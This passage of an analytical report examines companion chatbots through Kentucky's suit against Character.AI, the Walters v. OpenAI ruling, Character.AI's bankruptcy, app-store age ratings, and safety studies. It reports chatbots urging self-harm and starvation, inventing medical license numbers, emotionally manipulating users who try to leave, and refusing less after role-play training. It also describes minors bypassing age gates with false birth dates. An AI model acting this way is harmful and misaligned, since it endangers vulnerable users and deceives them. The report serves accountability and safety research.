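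This is good evidence that the founders understood the general risk, but weaker evidence about Character.AI itself, because LaMDA was a different product and Google may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public.

The evidence about what the company learned later is more specific. In January, Kentucky blacked out material the company had given it in confidence. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the full version, which the state filed on October 7. One chatbot allegedly called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended starvation to lose weight. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. Because these passages had been confidential, the transcripts probably came from the company's own records.

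The company stores millions of conversations, and its employees may never have read a particular one, so a user's March 2025 email to its help center is better evidence of what the company knew. The user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, called them "just a kid who have mental illness" and urged them to jump off a bridge. According to Kentucky, the help center replied with an automated message promising to look into the report.

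Horwitz cautions that it is unclear how the chats came about, and Kentucky did not give the age of everyone involved. The fiction label has some force when a user writes a bully into a story and should expect insults, but much less when a user has described a real wish to hurt themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies in October and couldn't. The company had added safeguards by then, so the attempt is poor evidence about the product in 2025.

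Citing a risk assessment by the children's media group Common Sense Media, Kentucky argues that the chatbots "contradict, and therefore negate" the disclaimers by claiming to be real. This is close to the FTC's reasoning about headlines and small print, with the character's claim in place of the headline. The state also complains that in December 2024 the company only strengthened its notice on therapist and doctor characters when it could have banned them. That criticism looks fair, since the Pennsylvania investigator found Emilie well over a year later.

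One of Kentucky's quotations is weaker evidence than it appears. The company's statement that "Characters are good at pretending to be real", which the state presents as marketing, comes from a help page for users who suspected that a person was typing. The company was presumably trying to tell them that they were not talking to a person.

Kentucky's answer to a possible Section 230 defense also carries a risk. The state argues that the harmful replies are the company's "own language outputs", not users' content. That would make the company the speaker, contrary to the idea behind lighter rules for fiction that nobody asserts what a character says. But it would also make it easier for the company to claim First Amendment protection. The state's claims about safety promises avoid this risk because they don't depend on who wrote the characters' lines.

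Kentucky is seeking an injunction, the return of profits, and up to $2,000 for each willful violation. The attorney general estimates that thousands of Kentuckians under 18 actively use the service (WKMS, 2026). If a court counted one willful violation for each of 5,000 minors, the penalty could reach $10 million.

### Why warnings helped OpenAI

Warnings about a chatbot's errors helped defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* (Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, 2025). The plaintiff, radio host Mark Walters, had not used ChatGPT himself. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked it to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link he had given it. When he tried again, it produced a summary in which the group accused Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.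 Riehl soon established that the story was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and Cason found that a reader in Riehl's position would not have. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't read the document, and Riehl knew from experience that its answers were sometimes made up. Cason also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages, so OpenAI would probably have won even without the warnings.

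The law professor Eugene Volokh had argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that such warnings should not be enough to avoid liability. Someone who repeats a damaging rumor can still be liable even if they admit it may be false. Otherwise a newspaper could avoid liability for any accusation by printing a notice that some of its stories are wrong. Volokh's argument is persuasive for a reader who knows only the general warning. But Riehl knew more, because ChatGPT's responses had described the specific obstacle to summarizing this document.

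The main difference from Emilie is that ChatGPT's first reply, like OpenAI's warnings, gave Riehl reason to doubt the summary. Character.AI's notice also gave users reason to doubt Emilie, but when the investigator asked about Emilie's license, the chatbot gave him a license number. *Walters* would have been a closer case if ChatGPT had told Riehl that it had read the court file and checked every name.

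The readers also differed. Riehl was a journalist who could and did compare the summary with the lawsuit itself. A user could look up Emilie's license number too, but someone sad and exhausted may not think of it, and a child may not know such records exist. Defamation law let Cason focus on one well-informed reader, but under the FTC's test, a company can't defend itself by showing that its most careful customer wouldn't be misled.

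OpenAI's warning asked users to check important facts, which they could do while still relying on ChatGPT. Character.AI asks users to treat everything as fiction, including the sympathy and encouragement that many of them came for. Users can't check sympathy against a court file as they could a factual claim, so they can follow the disclaimer only by no longer taking the sympathy seriously, and a user who did that might have little reason to come back.

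*Walters* is a decision by one trial court, and it doesn't bind judges in Pennsylvania or Kentucky.

### The bankruptcy and the 40 attorneys general

Five days after Kentucky filed the full complaint, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The timing may be a coincidence, since the company already had a $20 million opening bid from Disney, which must have taken longer than five days to arrange. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. In court papers quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company blamed both its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no bidder offered to keep it running.

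A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a government's action to enforce its regulatory laws. Pennsylvania can therefore still seek its injunction, and Kentucky can still try to prove that the company deceived people. Collecting a penalty would be harder, because Kentucky would have to compete with other creditors.

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They wrote that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice informed the court and possible buyers of the safety and privacy problems that any sale would have to address. It did not formally object to a sale, but it reserved the states' right to do so later.

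According to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026), one of the states' main concerns was that Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors' access were incomplete and easy to get around, and that a new owner could reverse them. The states were also concerned about users' messages, because people had told the characters about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. A buyer would be unlikely to treat those messages as fiction, even though the characters were fictional.

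Stenlund (2026) reports in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* that the judge let the sale process go ahead despite the attorneys general's complaint that it favored Disney over other bidders. The court approved the bidding rules on November 4, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. The court could still add conditions when it approves a sale.

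*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for the platform, will pay $24.7 million of its bid in cash, and that state regulators are pushing back. Disney also won a non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. In 2025 Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove its characters, complaining that the chatbots were sometimes "sexually exploitive". Disney has since hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, so Smirks and Pangs may have to find other people to run the safeguards.

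Excluding under-18 accounts from the sale addresses part of the states' concern. But Kentucky alleges that children get into open-ended chats by entering a false birth date. If the company counts those children as adults, their accounts and conversations may go to the buyer along with those of actual adults.

The company expects to complete both sales around December 31 if the court approves them at the December hearing, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

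## What app-store age ratings show about companion apps

Pennsylvania and Kentucky sued over a product that millions of people were already using. App stores act earlier, because they require an age rating before listing an app. The rating limits access, so it is part of the safety bar, but it depends largely on what developers report about their own products.

### How an app gets its rating

Apple gives every developer the same questionnaire, whatever the app is for. Developers report whether the app has features such as advertising or unrestricted web access, and whether content such as profanity or realistic violence appears infrequently or frequently. As Apple explains in *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games*, it calculates an age rating from the answers, and the developer may choose a higher one. Juniper's maker, whose website calls her a story for adults,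 can therefore keep her 13+ rating or raise it to 18+.

Apple describes the rating as a recommended minimum age. Parental controls on Apple devices can use it to block a child from an app if the parents have turned them on, but for everyone else the rating is only advice.

In July 2025, Apple kept its 4+ and 9+ ratings but replaced 12+ and 17+ with 13+, 16+ and 18+. It re-rated existing apps using the answers their developers had already given, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). Devices running older operating systems still show the old ratings. The table uses Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* to compare the two scales for content that a companion chatbot might produce.

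| What the developer declares | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent mature or suggestive themes | 9+ | 9+ |
| Infrequent medical or treatment information | 12+ | 13+ |
| Infrequent sexual content or nudity | 12+ | 13+ |
| Frequent medical or treatment information | 17+ | 16+ |
| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 17+ | 16+ |
| Frequent sexual content or nudity | 17+ | 18+ |
| A virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content | No such question | 18+, since November 2026 |

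The 2025 questionnaire had no separate question about chatbots. In *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices named after the latest one, Apple reminded developers to consider how "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" affect the frequency of sensitive content. In July 2026, Apple added questions about social media feeds.

Apple first asked developers about AI companions on November 16, 2026, and every developer has to answer by January 12, 2027. The same question covers dating between real people, and *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps* (Moon, 2026) presents it mainly as a rule for dating apps.

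Apple's questionnaire makes some allowance for fiction. Frequent violence that is exaggerated and easy to tell from real life leads to a 13+ rating, while frequent realistic violence leads to 18+. It makes no similar allowance for romance. The new question covers a lasting character that has romantic exchanges with the user "whether scripted or generated", so a love scene with a fantasy character leads to the same rating as a dating service.

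An entertainment label doesn't directly lower an app's age rating, since developers answer the same rating questions in every category. The label can even bring a little more supervision, because Apple's new Time Allowances let parents limit the time their children spend on apps listed under Entertainment or Games. Juniper's maker listed her under "lifestyle", so she is in neither category.

That choice also helps Juniper's maker avoid a question about medical devices. In the US, Britain and the European Economic Area, Apple now requires some developers to state whether their app is a regulated medical device. The rule covers apps listed under medicine or health and fitness, and apps whose developers declare frequent medical information. A developer can answer no, but Juniper's maker won't have to answer at all if it keeps her under "lifestyle" and declares her medical advice infrequent.

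Google Play relies on outside bodies for age ratings. According to the *App Store Age Ratings Guide* from Capgo, which sells tools to app developers, the developer fills in one questionnaire for the International Age Rating Coalition, and regional authorities then issue their own ratings. The authorities include the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in North America and PEGI in Europe, both of which began by rating video games. A companion chatbot on an Android phone therefore gets its rating from a system built for games, even if its maker has never called it a game.

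### What a questionnaire about content can miss

The words "infrequent" and "frequent" work well for a finished film, because someone can watch it and count the fights. A chatbot's developer has to predict conversations that haven't happened yet. Since one user may never see a sexual message while another sees little else, even an honest average could be wrong for both.

A companion app can also change after it receives its age rating. In *Cannot Update Age Rating*, a thread on Apple's developer site, an Apple engineer explains that developers update a rating when they submit a new version of the app. But a chatbot company can replace the model on its own servers without submitting a new version, and the characters may then behave differently under the old rating.

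Some of the risk may not be in the content, which is a harder problem. Suppose Juniper never swears, flirts or mentions medicine, but tells a lonely twelve-year-old every night that his friends will let him down and that she never will. Her maker could plausibly answer all of Apple's questions truthfully and get a 4+ rating. The messaging question wouldn't help, because it covers only messages between users. The November question wouldn't apply either, because Juniper acts as a friend rather than a girlfriend.

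Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* recommends examining AI companions for manipulation and emotional dependency, "not just the topics companions will discuss". It also recommends that nobody under 18 use them.

In Apple's defense, developers would struggle to answer a question about emotional reliance before release. They can count swear words in a script, but they probably can't predict how many users will come to depend on a character. Apple could instead ask about features that might encourage reliance, such as the ones New York uses to define a companion.

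Rauh and colleagues (2026) quote store descriptions in which developers promise that their apps will "provide support, companionship, solace" or be a "romantic partner or mentor". These descriptions invite people to rely on the product, whereas labeling it as fiction implies that they won't.

### Deepsee.io's count

Deepsee.io, a company that sells data on the quality of advertising space, compared companion apps' age ratings in a study last updated on July 15, 2026. PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising, reports the results in detail. The researchers found 1,464 listings for companion chatbots on Google Play and 2,882 on Apple's App Store. Because 306 apps appeared on both stores, these 4,346 listings represent about 4,040 separate products.

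Deepsee.io counted an app as open to minors if its rating was Teen or lower on Google Play, or 12+ or lower on the App Store. By that measure, 2,589 of the 4,346 listings (60%) were open to minors. The stores differed a good deal:

- On Google Play, 1,120 of 1,464 listings (77%) were open to minors.
- On the App Store, 1,469 of 2,882 (51%) were. Most of these, 1,058 apps or 37% of all the App Store listings, had the lowest rating of 4+.

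Apps rated 4+ included "AI Boyfriend Chat - Husby" and "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend". On Google Play, "Crave AI Soulmate" was rated Everyone and had 5 million downloads.

Deepsee.io used Apple's old age ratings a year after Apple had replaced them, perhaps because it collected the ratings that older devices show. The old 12+ group roughly matches today's 13+, while the old 17+ group is now split between 16+ and 18+. A companion app with frequent suggestive themes but no sexual content would have moved from 17+ to 16+, which Apple considers suitable for a sixteen-year-old. If a minor is anyone under 18, 51% is probably too low for the App Store.

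These percentages describe listings, however, not use. On the App Store, 17+ apps made up 49% of the listings but received 81% of all user reviews and star ratings, which suggests that most people were using apps rated 17+. On Google Play, the ten most popular apps had about 44% of the downloads, and 86% of the listings had 100,000 downloads or fewer. Some download figures also look unreliable. "Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI", one of the study's most striking examples, had an Everyone rating and a reported million downloads but no user ratings.

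Deepsee.io also has a commercial interest in the result. It warns advertisers that companion apps are a high-risk category, and unreliable store ratings give advertisers a good reason to buy its data. But the ratings are public, so readers can easily check whether the firm made them up. The judgment about which apps count as companions is more open to dispute.

Deepsee.io compared ratings with titles and descriptions, and did not test how thousands of chatbots reply. A 4+ rating on a virtual girlfriend app is good evidence that the rating is wrong or the name is misleading, but it doesn't prove that the app produced anything harmful or that any child used it. An 18+ rating also doesn't prove that an app responds well to an adult in crisis.

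The study also found that companion apps were much more likely than other AI apps to use phrases such as "emotional support" in their descriptions. On Google Play, "mental health" was among the most overrepresented phrases in their titles. Deepsee.io concluded that someone who searches a store for mental health support is disproportionately likely to be shown a companion app. Developers may call the characters fiction in their terms, but they want people who need help to find the apps.

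### The same app on two stores

Of the 306 apps on both stores, 106 (35%) were open to minors on Google Play but had a 17+ rating from Apple. Only four differed in the other direction. Replika and Character.AI were both among the 106.

The split of 106 to four seems to reflect a difference between the two rating systems, which use different questions and weigh the answers differently. PPC Land instead treats it as a sign that developers describe the same product differently on each store. Some may, but careless or dishonest developers would presumably make mistakes in both directions.

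Character.AI had a Teen rating and 50 million downloads on Google Play after the company had stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. If teenagers can only read stories and public chats, that rating may be fair for the version they are supposed to see.

The rating then depends on whether the app can identify teenagers. Deepsee.io tested this on a new Android device. When its researchers entered a minor's birth date, the app blocked open-ended chat as promised. They then registered a second account on the same device with an adult's birth date and had the unrestricted version within minutes, without being asked for any documents. This supports Kentucky's allegation that children can get around the ban by entering a false date.

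### Ratings that changed

On Google Play, 56 of the companion apps had changed rating, most of them to a higher age, as would be expected if developers corrected their mistakes over time. PolyBuzz, for example, went from Teen to Mature 17+, after attracting many of its users under the lower rating. But some ratings fell. Replika went from Mature 17+ to Teen, and "Vivy AI Chat, AI Girlfriend" went from Mature 17+ to Everyone.

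On the App Store, 252 apps had changed age ratings, with 132 lowered and 120 raised. Fifty-seven dropped from the old scale's highest rating, 17+, to its lowest, 4+.

PPC Land concludes that such ratings follow developers' incentives rather than the content of their apps. Developers do have an incentive to choose a lower age rating, since it lets more people download the app. But the figures don't show whether the apps had changed. A company that removes sexual role-play has a good reason to lower its rating, and Apple's new questionnaire made developers reconsider their answers during this period. These explanations are less convincing for the 57 apps that went from 17+ to 4+, because an app with frequent sexual content would have to be thoroughly rebuilt to have none. However, some of the 57 may have been rated 17+ only because they let users browse the web.

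Apple collects answers and also reviews apps before listing them. It reports that in one year it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues. It forbids developers to hide features during review and reveal them later. But a reviewer could question a 4+ rating on an app called "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend" from its name alone.

### Grok's companion Ani

In July 2025, xAI added animated characters to the iPhone app for Grok, its general assistant. One was Ani, an anime woman in a short black dress and fishnet stockings. In instructions quoted in 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots*, xAI told the model to play the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" with "an extremely jealous personality". The journalist Casey Newton tested Ani and found that it would describe virtual sex, including bondage.

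Apple's App Store listed Grok as 12+. The listing declared three kinds of content, all infrequent or mild: mature or suggestive themes, medical or treatment information, and profanity or crude humor. On Apple's old scale, the declared levels of suggestive themes and profanity required only a 9+ rating, so the 12+ came from the medical information. The rating did not reflect the app's jealous girlfriend character, who would describe sex.

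Under the tiers Apple introduced later that month, the same three answers give 13+, so the rating could go up by a year without anyone reconsidering Ani.

xAI might have argued that its answers were accurate for the app as a whole. Most people presumably used Grok for other things, so sexual conversations could have been infrequent overall while being very frequent for anyone who chose Ani. A questionnaire based on frequency suits an app with one purpose better than a general assistant with a companion inside it. If the company did reason this way, it gave parents a poor guide to what a twelve-year-old would find after a few taps.

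The November 2026 question partly solves this problem because it isn't about frequency. One character that has romantic exchanges with users is enough to make the whole app 18+. Apple lets developers of social media apps say they have disabled social media features for children under 13, but lists no similar option for companions. A company that offers romance only to adults may therefore have to choose between removing it and giving up its younger users on the App Store. This rule is much firmer than a disclaimer, though Apple still relies on the developer's answer to learn about the character.

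The rule should at least help with a common use. PPC Land cites research by the family-safety company Aura that found sexual or romantic role-play was the largest category of children's conversations with AI companions.

### An earlier audit

Parents' groups had complained about low ratings before Apple changed its tiers. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* describes an audit by the child-safety groups Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action. Working with a researcher, they reviewed as many apps rated 4+, 9+ or 12+ as they could in 24 hours, choosing from categories they considered risky. They found over 200 with content or features that worried them, including AI girlfriend apps.

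MSPoweruser's *Apple's App Store under fire for letting 12-year-old kids download inappropriate apps* puts the total reviewed at 800, so about a quarter had problems. That share doesn't apply to the whole store, because the groups deliberately looked where they expected problems. They also worked so quickly that one person reviewing all 800 apps nonstop would have had less than two minutes for each.

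The earlier audit looked at what the apps offered but covered only a small, selective group, while Deepsee.io's study covered far more companion apps but mostly read their labels. Both found virtual girlfriends with ratings for young children. Apple's overhaul came between the two studies, so the more detailed questions had not fixed the problem by July 2026. It is too early to know whether the question about romantic companions will work better, because many developers may not have answered it yet.

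### Age checks by app stores

An accurate age rating is of little use if nobody knows how old the user is. Texas tried to address this with the App Store Accountability Act (SB 2420), which requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase.

The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a federal district court blocked it. On May 28, the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce it during the appeal because the state was likely to succeed, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. Opponents, who argue that the law violates users' right to free speech, then asked the Supreme Court to block enforcement. ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito refused on July 6 in two one-sentence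 orders. The orders left the law in force while the case continued but did not decide whether it is constitutional.

Apple began applying the law to new accounts in Texas on June 4. Parents must approve each download by a child under 18 and can withdraw their approval later. Developers can ask Apple for a user's age group. They can also detect when an app's rating changes and ask the parent for consent again where the law requires it. Apple has prepared similar tools for laws in Utah and Louisiana.

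For companion apps, the most useful part of the law may be the age information. Character.AI asked users for a birth date and accepted whatever they entered. If an app got the user's age group from Apple, users would find it harder to lie about their age by opening a second account, at least on a phone whose owner's age Apple has checked. Apple objects that the law requires people to hand over sensitive personal information to download any app, even a weather app. That is a real drawback, and a law limited to companions and other riskier apps would reduce it. Legislators would then have to define a companion, which California and New York have already done in different ways.

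The law makes an accurate rating more important. A father in Houston who is asked to approve an AI friend app for his daughter will probably look at the age rating beside its name. If the developer's answers produced a 4+ rating, he may approve a virtual girlfriend app for her even if Apple has verified her age correctly.

App stores' ratings and age checks also don't apply to companions that people use on ordinary websites. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes OpenCharacter, a platform that a developer named Luong built and ran alone until an undisclosed buyer acquired it. Users could connect their own AI models, including ones without safety guardrails. Luong read many of the conversations and found them disturbing. Most were romantic or sexual role-play, and Luong thought the users were "on the younger side", but the platform never collected their ages.

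## Tests of how companion apps and general assistants respond

An age rating depends on what a developer expects its chatbot to produce. Researchers can check the chatbot's behavior more directly by posing as a person in trouble and reading its replies. Companion apps have mostly done worse than general assistants in these tests, sometimes by a wide margin. But a few assistants have also done badly, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the entertainment label.

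### Teenagers in an emergency

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants on the same health emergencies. They chose from the most visited consumer chatbots, leaving out pornographic ones and those developed for mental health. One researcher, posing as a teenager, wrote to each chatbot about three situations adapted from medical teaching cases: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use.

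Two pediatricians then scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. They rated three qualities on a three-point scale and answered two yes-or-no questions about getting the teenager more help. The table gives the number of conversations that received the top rating or a yes.

| | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
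| Clinically appropriate | 10 (22%) | 25 (83%) |
| Recognized the need for more care | 18 (40%) | 27 (90%) |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 5 (11%) | 22 (73%) |
| Empathetic | 19 (42%) | 28 (93%) |
| Understandable | 32 (71%) | 29 (97%) |

The empathy result is the most awkward for companion companies, because someone might accept that an AI friend knows less than an assistant about crisis services and still expect it to be kinder.

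The scoring has two weaknesses. The pediatricians may have recognized companions by their in-character answers, even if no one had told them which chatbots were companions. Each chatbot also took part in three conversations, so one bad product counts three times, and the statistics overstate how certain a comparison of 15 products with 10 can be. Still, neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between 22% and 83%.

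An adult with suicidal thoughts needs much the same response as the teenager did, so a minimum age doesn't remove the need for a policy on self-harm. Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18, compared with four of the 10 assistants. Only seven of the companions had a content policy on self-harm, while all 10 assistants did.

### Suicidal users in longer conversations

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 20-turn conversations with chatbots. Each person had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. A second language model checked all 960 conversations for nine kinds of harmful chatbot behavior, such as validating harmful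 beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, and the therapist did no better than the bully. The scoring may partly explain this, because it penalizes taking the place of professional care, which a character playing a therapist can hardly avoid. That explanation does not apply to the best friend, whose average number of harmful behaviors per conversation doubled from 10.6 to 21.2 when the user had a suicide plan. Replika's average tripled from 6.0 to 18.0, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

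GPT-5.4 did the marking and may have scored GPT-5.5 too generously, since both come from the same company. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, which is a weaker check than reviewing its marks. Such a bias can't explain why Claude, a competitor's model, scored best.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) sent messages to Character.AI from nine simulated users in 25 scenarios and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. Harm was most frequent when the chatbot supported and mirrored a user who had expressed a risky intention or a harmful belief. Open hostility was a smaller problem. The researchers had already found the same pattern on Replika.

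A small pilot study, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested ten chatbots with six harmful proposals from simulated teenagers. The two companions endorsed an average of 3.5 proposals, and the eight chatbots in the role of therapist endorsed an average of 1.5. The comparison is weak because it included only two companions. When a simulated depressed girl said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", one companion welcomed the idea and described eternity as a place where they could be together, free from pain. Like the Daenerys character's request that Sewell Setzer come home, the reply contained no claim that anyone could check.

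### General assistants that did badly

Grok, xAI's general assistant, is the clearest exception to the pattern. Liao, Lim and colleagues tested it in its ordinary mode, without its animated companions, yet it scored among the companion apps. It recognized the danger in 85% of conversations, but that evidently didn't make it respond well. Once the user had a suicide plan, every conversation contained five or more harmful behaviors.

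Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes Grok's problems with younger users and rates its risk "unacceptable", the same rating the group gave Character.AI, Nomi and Replika in April 2025. Between November 2025 and January 22, 2026, testers used accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds in the iPhone app (rated 13+ by then), on Grok's website and on the social network X. They tried free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off.

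Grok elaborated on users' delusions, discouraged them from seeking professional help, and gave appropriate responses only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. The website didn't ask users their age. In the app, users who said they were under 18 could talk to just one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Good Rudi was plainly fictional, but during long conversations it began to reply in the adult companions' voices and with sexual content.

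Common Sense Media also found features that seem designed to bring users back. Grok's companions acted possessively and compared themselves with users' real friends. The app sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenes, and rewarded regular visits with new clothes for the companion. The testers used no sophisticated tricks to bypass safeguards, so an ordinary teenager could have had similar conversations. However, they were looking for failures, and their main findings don't show how often these happen.

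The general assistants Perplexity and Meta AI had the worst scores in a test that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published in March 2026. The testers opened accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland, posed as teenagers planning violent attacks, and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted the supposed attacker in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

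Character.AI failed in a different way, by encouraging violence in seven cases. Perplexity continued its usual function of finding information, even for someone planning an attack. Calling a product an assistant does not make it safe, and the same products can rank quite differently on a test of violent plans than on a test of suicidal ones.

### False medical licenses

Soon after Pennsylvania sued over Emilie's license, a Spotlight PA reporter tried a similar test on other services (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). The reporter used articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-play chatbots, gave them lists of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi claimed to have Pennsylvania medical licenses and gave false license numbers. Under the same circumstances,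 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

How each character became a doctor matters. On Talkie, White found "Dr. Jenna" ready-made, with more than 37,000 "connectors". The character said the symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its license number as 12345. Replika and Nomi require users to create their own characters. White's Replika character at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It supplied a license number only after White told it that it was a doctor.

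Kindroid argued that when a user asks a physician character for a license number, the model "produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role". This is a good defense of the Replika character, because a user who has just assigned a chatbot the role of doctor is unlikely to believe it is a real one. The argument is less persuasive for Dr. Jenna, whose role was set before White arrived.

The developers who replied to White said their products were only for entertainment. Replika added that it was designed to support users "in making thoughtful choices". That aim, like its wellness claims, depends on users taking some of its replies seriously.

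### How companions respond to goodbye

Most of these tests concern emergencies, but a companion app can also act against a user's wishes in ordinary conversations. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave. Users said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot data, so an app often has a clear signal that the user wants to stop.

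The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. It held 200 conversations on each app and said goodbye after four exchanges in each. Two people then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

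Flourish presents itself as a "wellness buddy", and De Freitas and colleagues take its result as evidence that what an app is designed for affects how it behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, so it had less to gain from keeping people talking. A caring description is not enough, since Replika has one too. The study didn't test general assistants.

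The team then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4, said goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who received the polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for about 16 seconds. Those told that the chatbot had one more thing to tell them sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for about 98 seconds.

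In another reply, the chatbot role-played grabbing the user by the arm and said, "No, you're not going." Although the restraint was fictional, people sent an average of 1.6 further messages. Some were annoyed, and others politely offered to come back later. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. The delays were short, and the participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how the same line affects someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

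### Whether role-play weakens safety

Role-play itself might make a chatbot less safe, however its maker labels the product. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Talkie, with 5,000 challenging questions from a standard safety test. On average, 65.1% of the characters' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models without characters.

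The researchers acknowledge that some of those answers belong in fiction, because a world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth". They were more concerned that characters also gave advice on real crimes. Villains and criminals were among the least safe characters, and humble and optimistic ones were among the safest. On 13 of the 16 platforms, the most popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones, so a platform that tightens its rules may lose users.

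Wei and colleagues suspected that training models for role-play had damaged their safeguards, but they couldn't inspect the platforms' systems. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training a separate copy of one small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to play each of 95 characters. The original refused 98.46% of a set of harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.78% on average. The refusal rate fell most for copies playing villains. The title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful manner the model used to justify a harmful action.

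Companies can avoid part of the safety loss that comes from training a model to play characters. For each training example, the researchers measured whether it better fitted the character or a version of the model given unsafe instructions. If it fitted the unsafe version better, they kept the model close to its original behavior on that example. In a comparison on ten characters, ordinary role-play training cut the average refusal rate across three sets of harmful requests from 95% to 73%. The new method kept it at 87%, with about the same quality of role-play.

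*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found that adding role-play instructions to training data usually harms safety, but that the effect varies by model. The instructions made Llama-3 less safe but sometimes made Mistral and Qwen2 safer.

Companies can also assign a model a role through written instructions, without retraining it. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona were at first more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models without one. They also refused harmless requests more often. As conversations went on, they refused more unsafe requests and behaved more like the models without personas.

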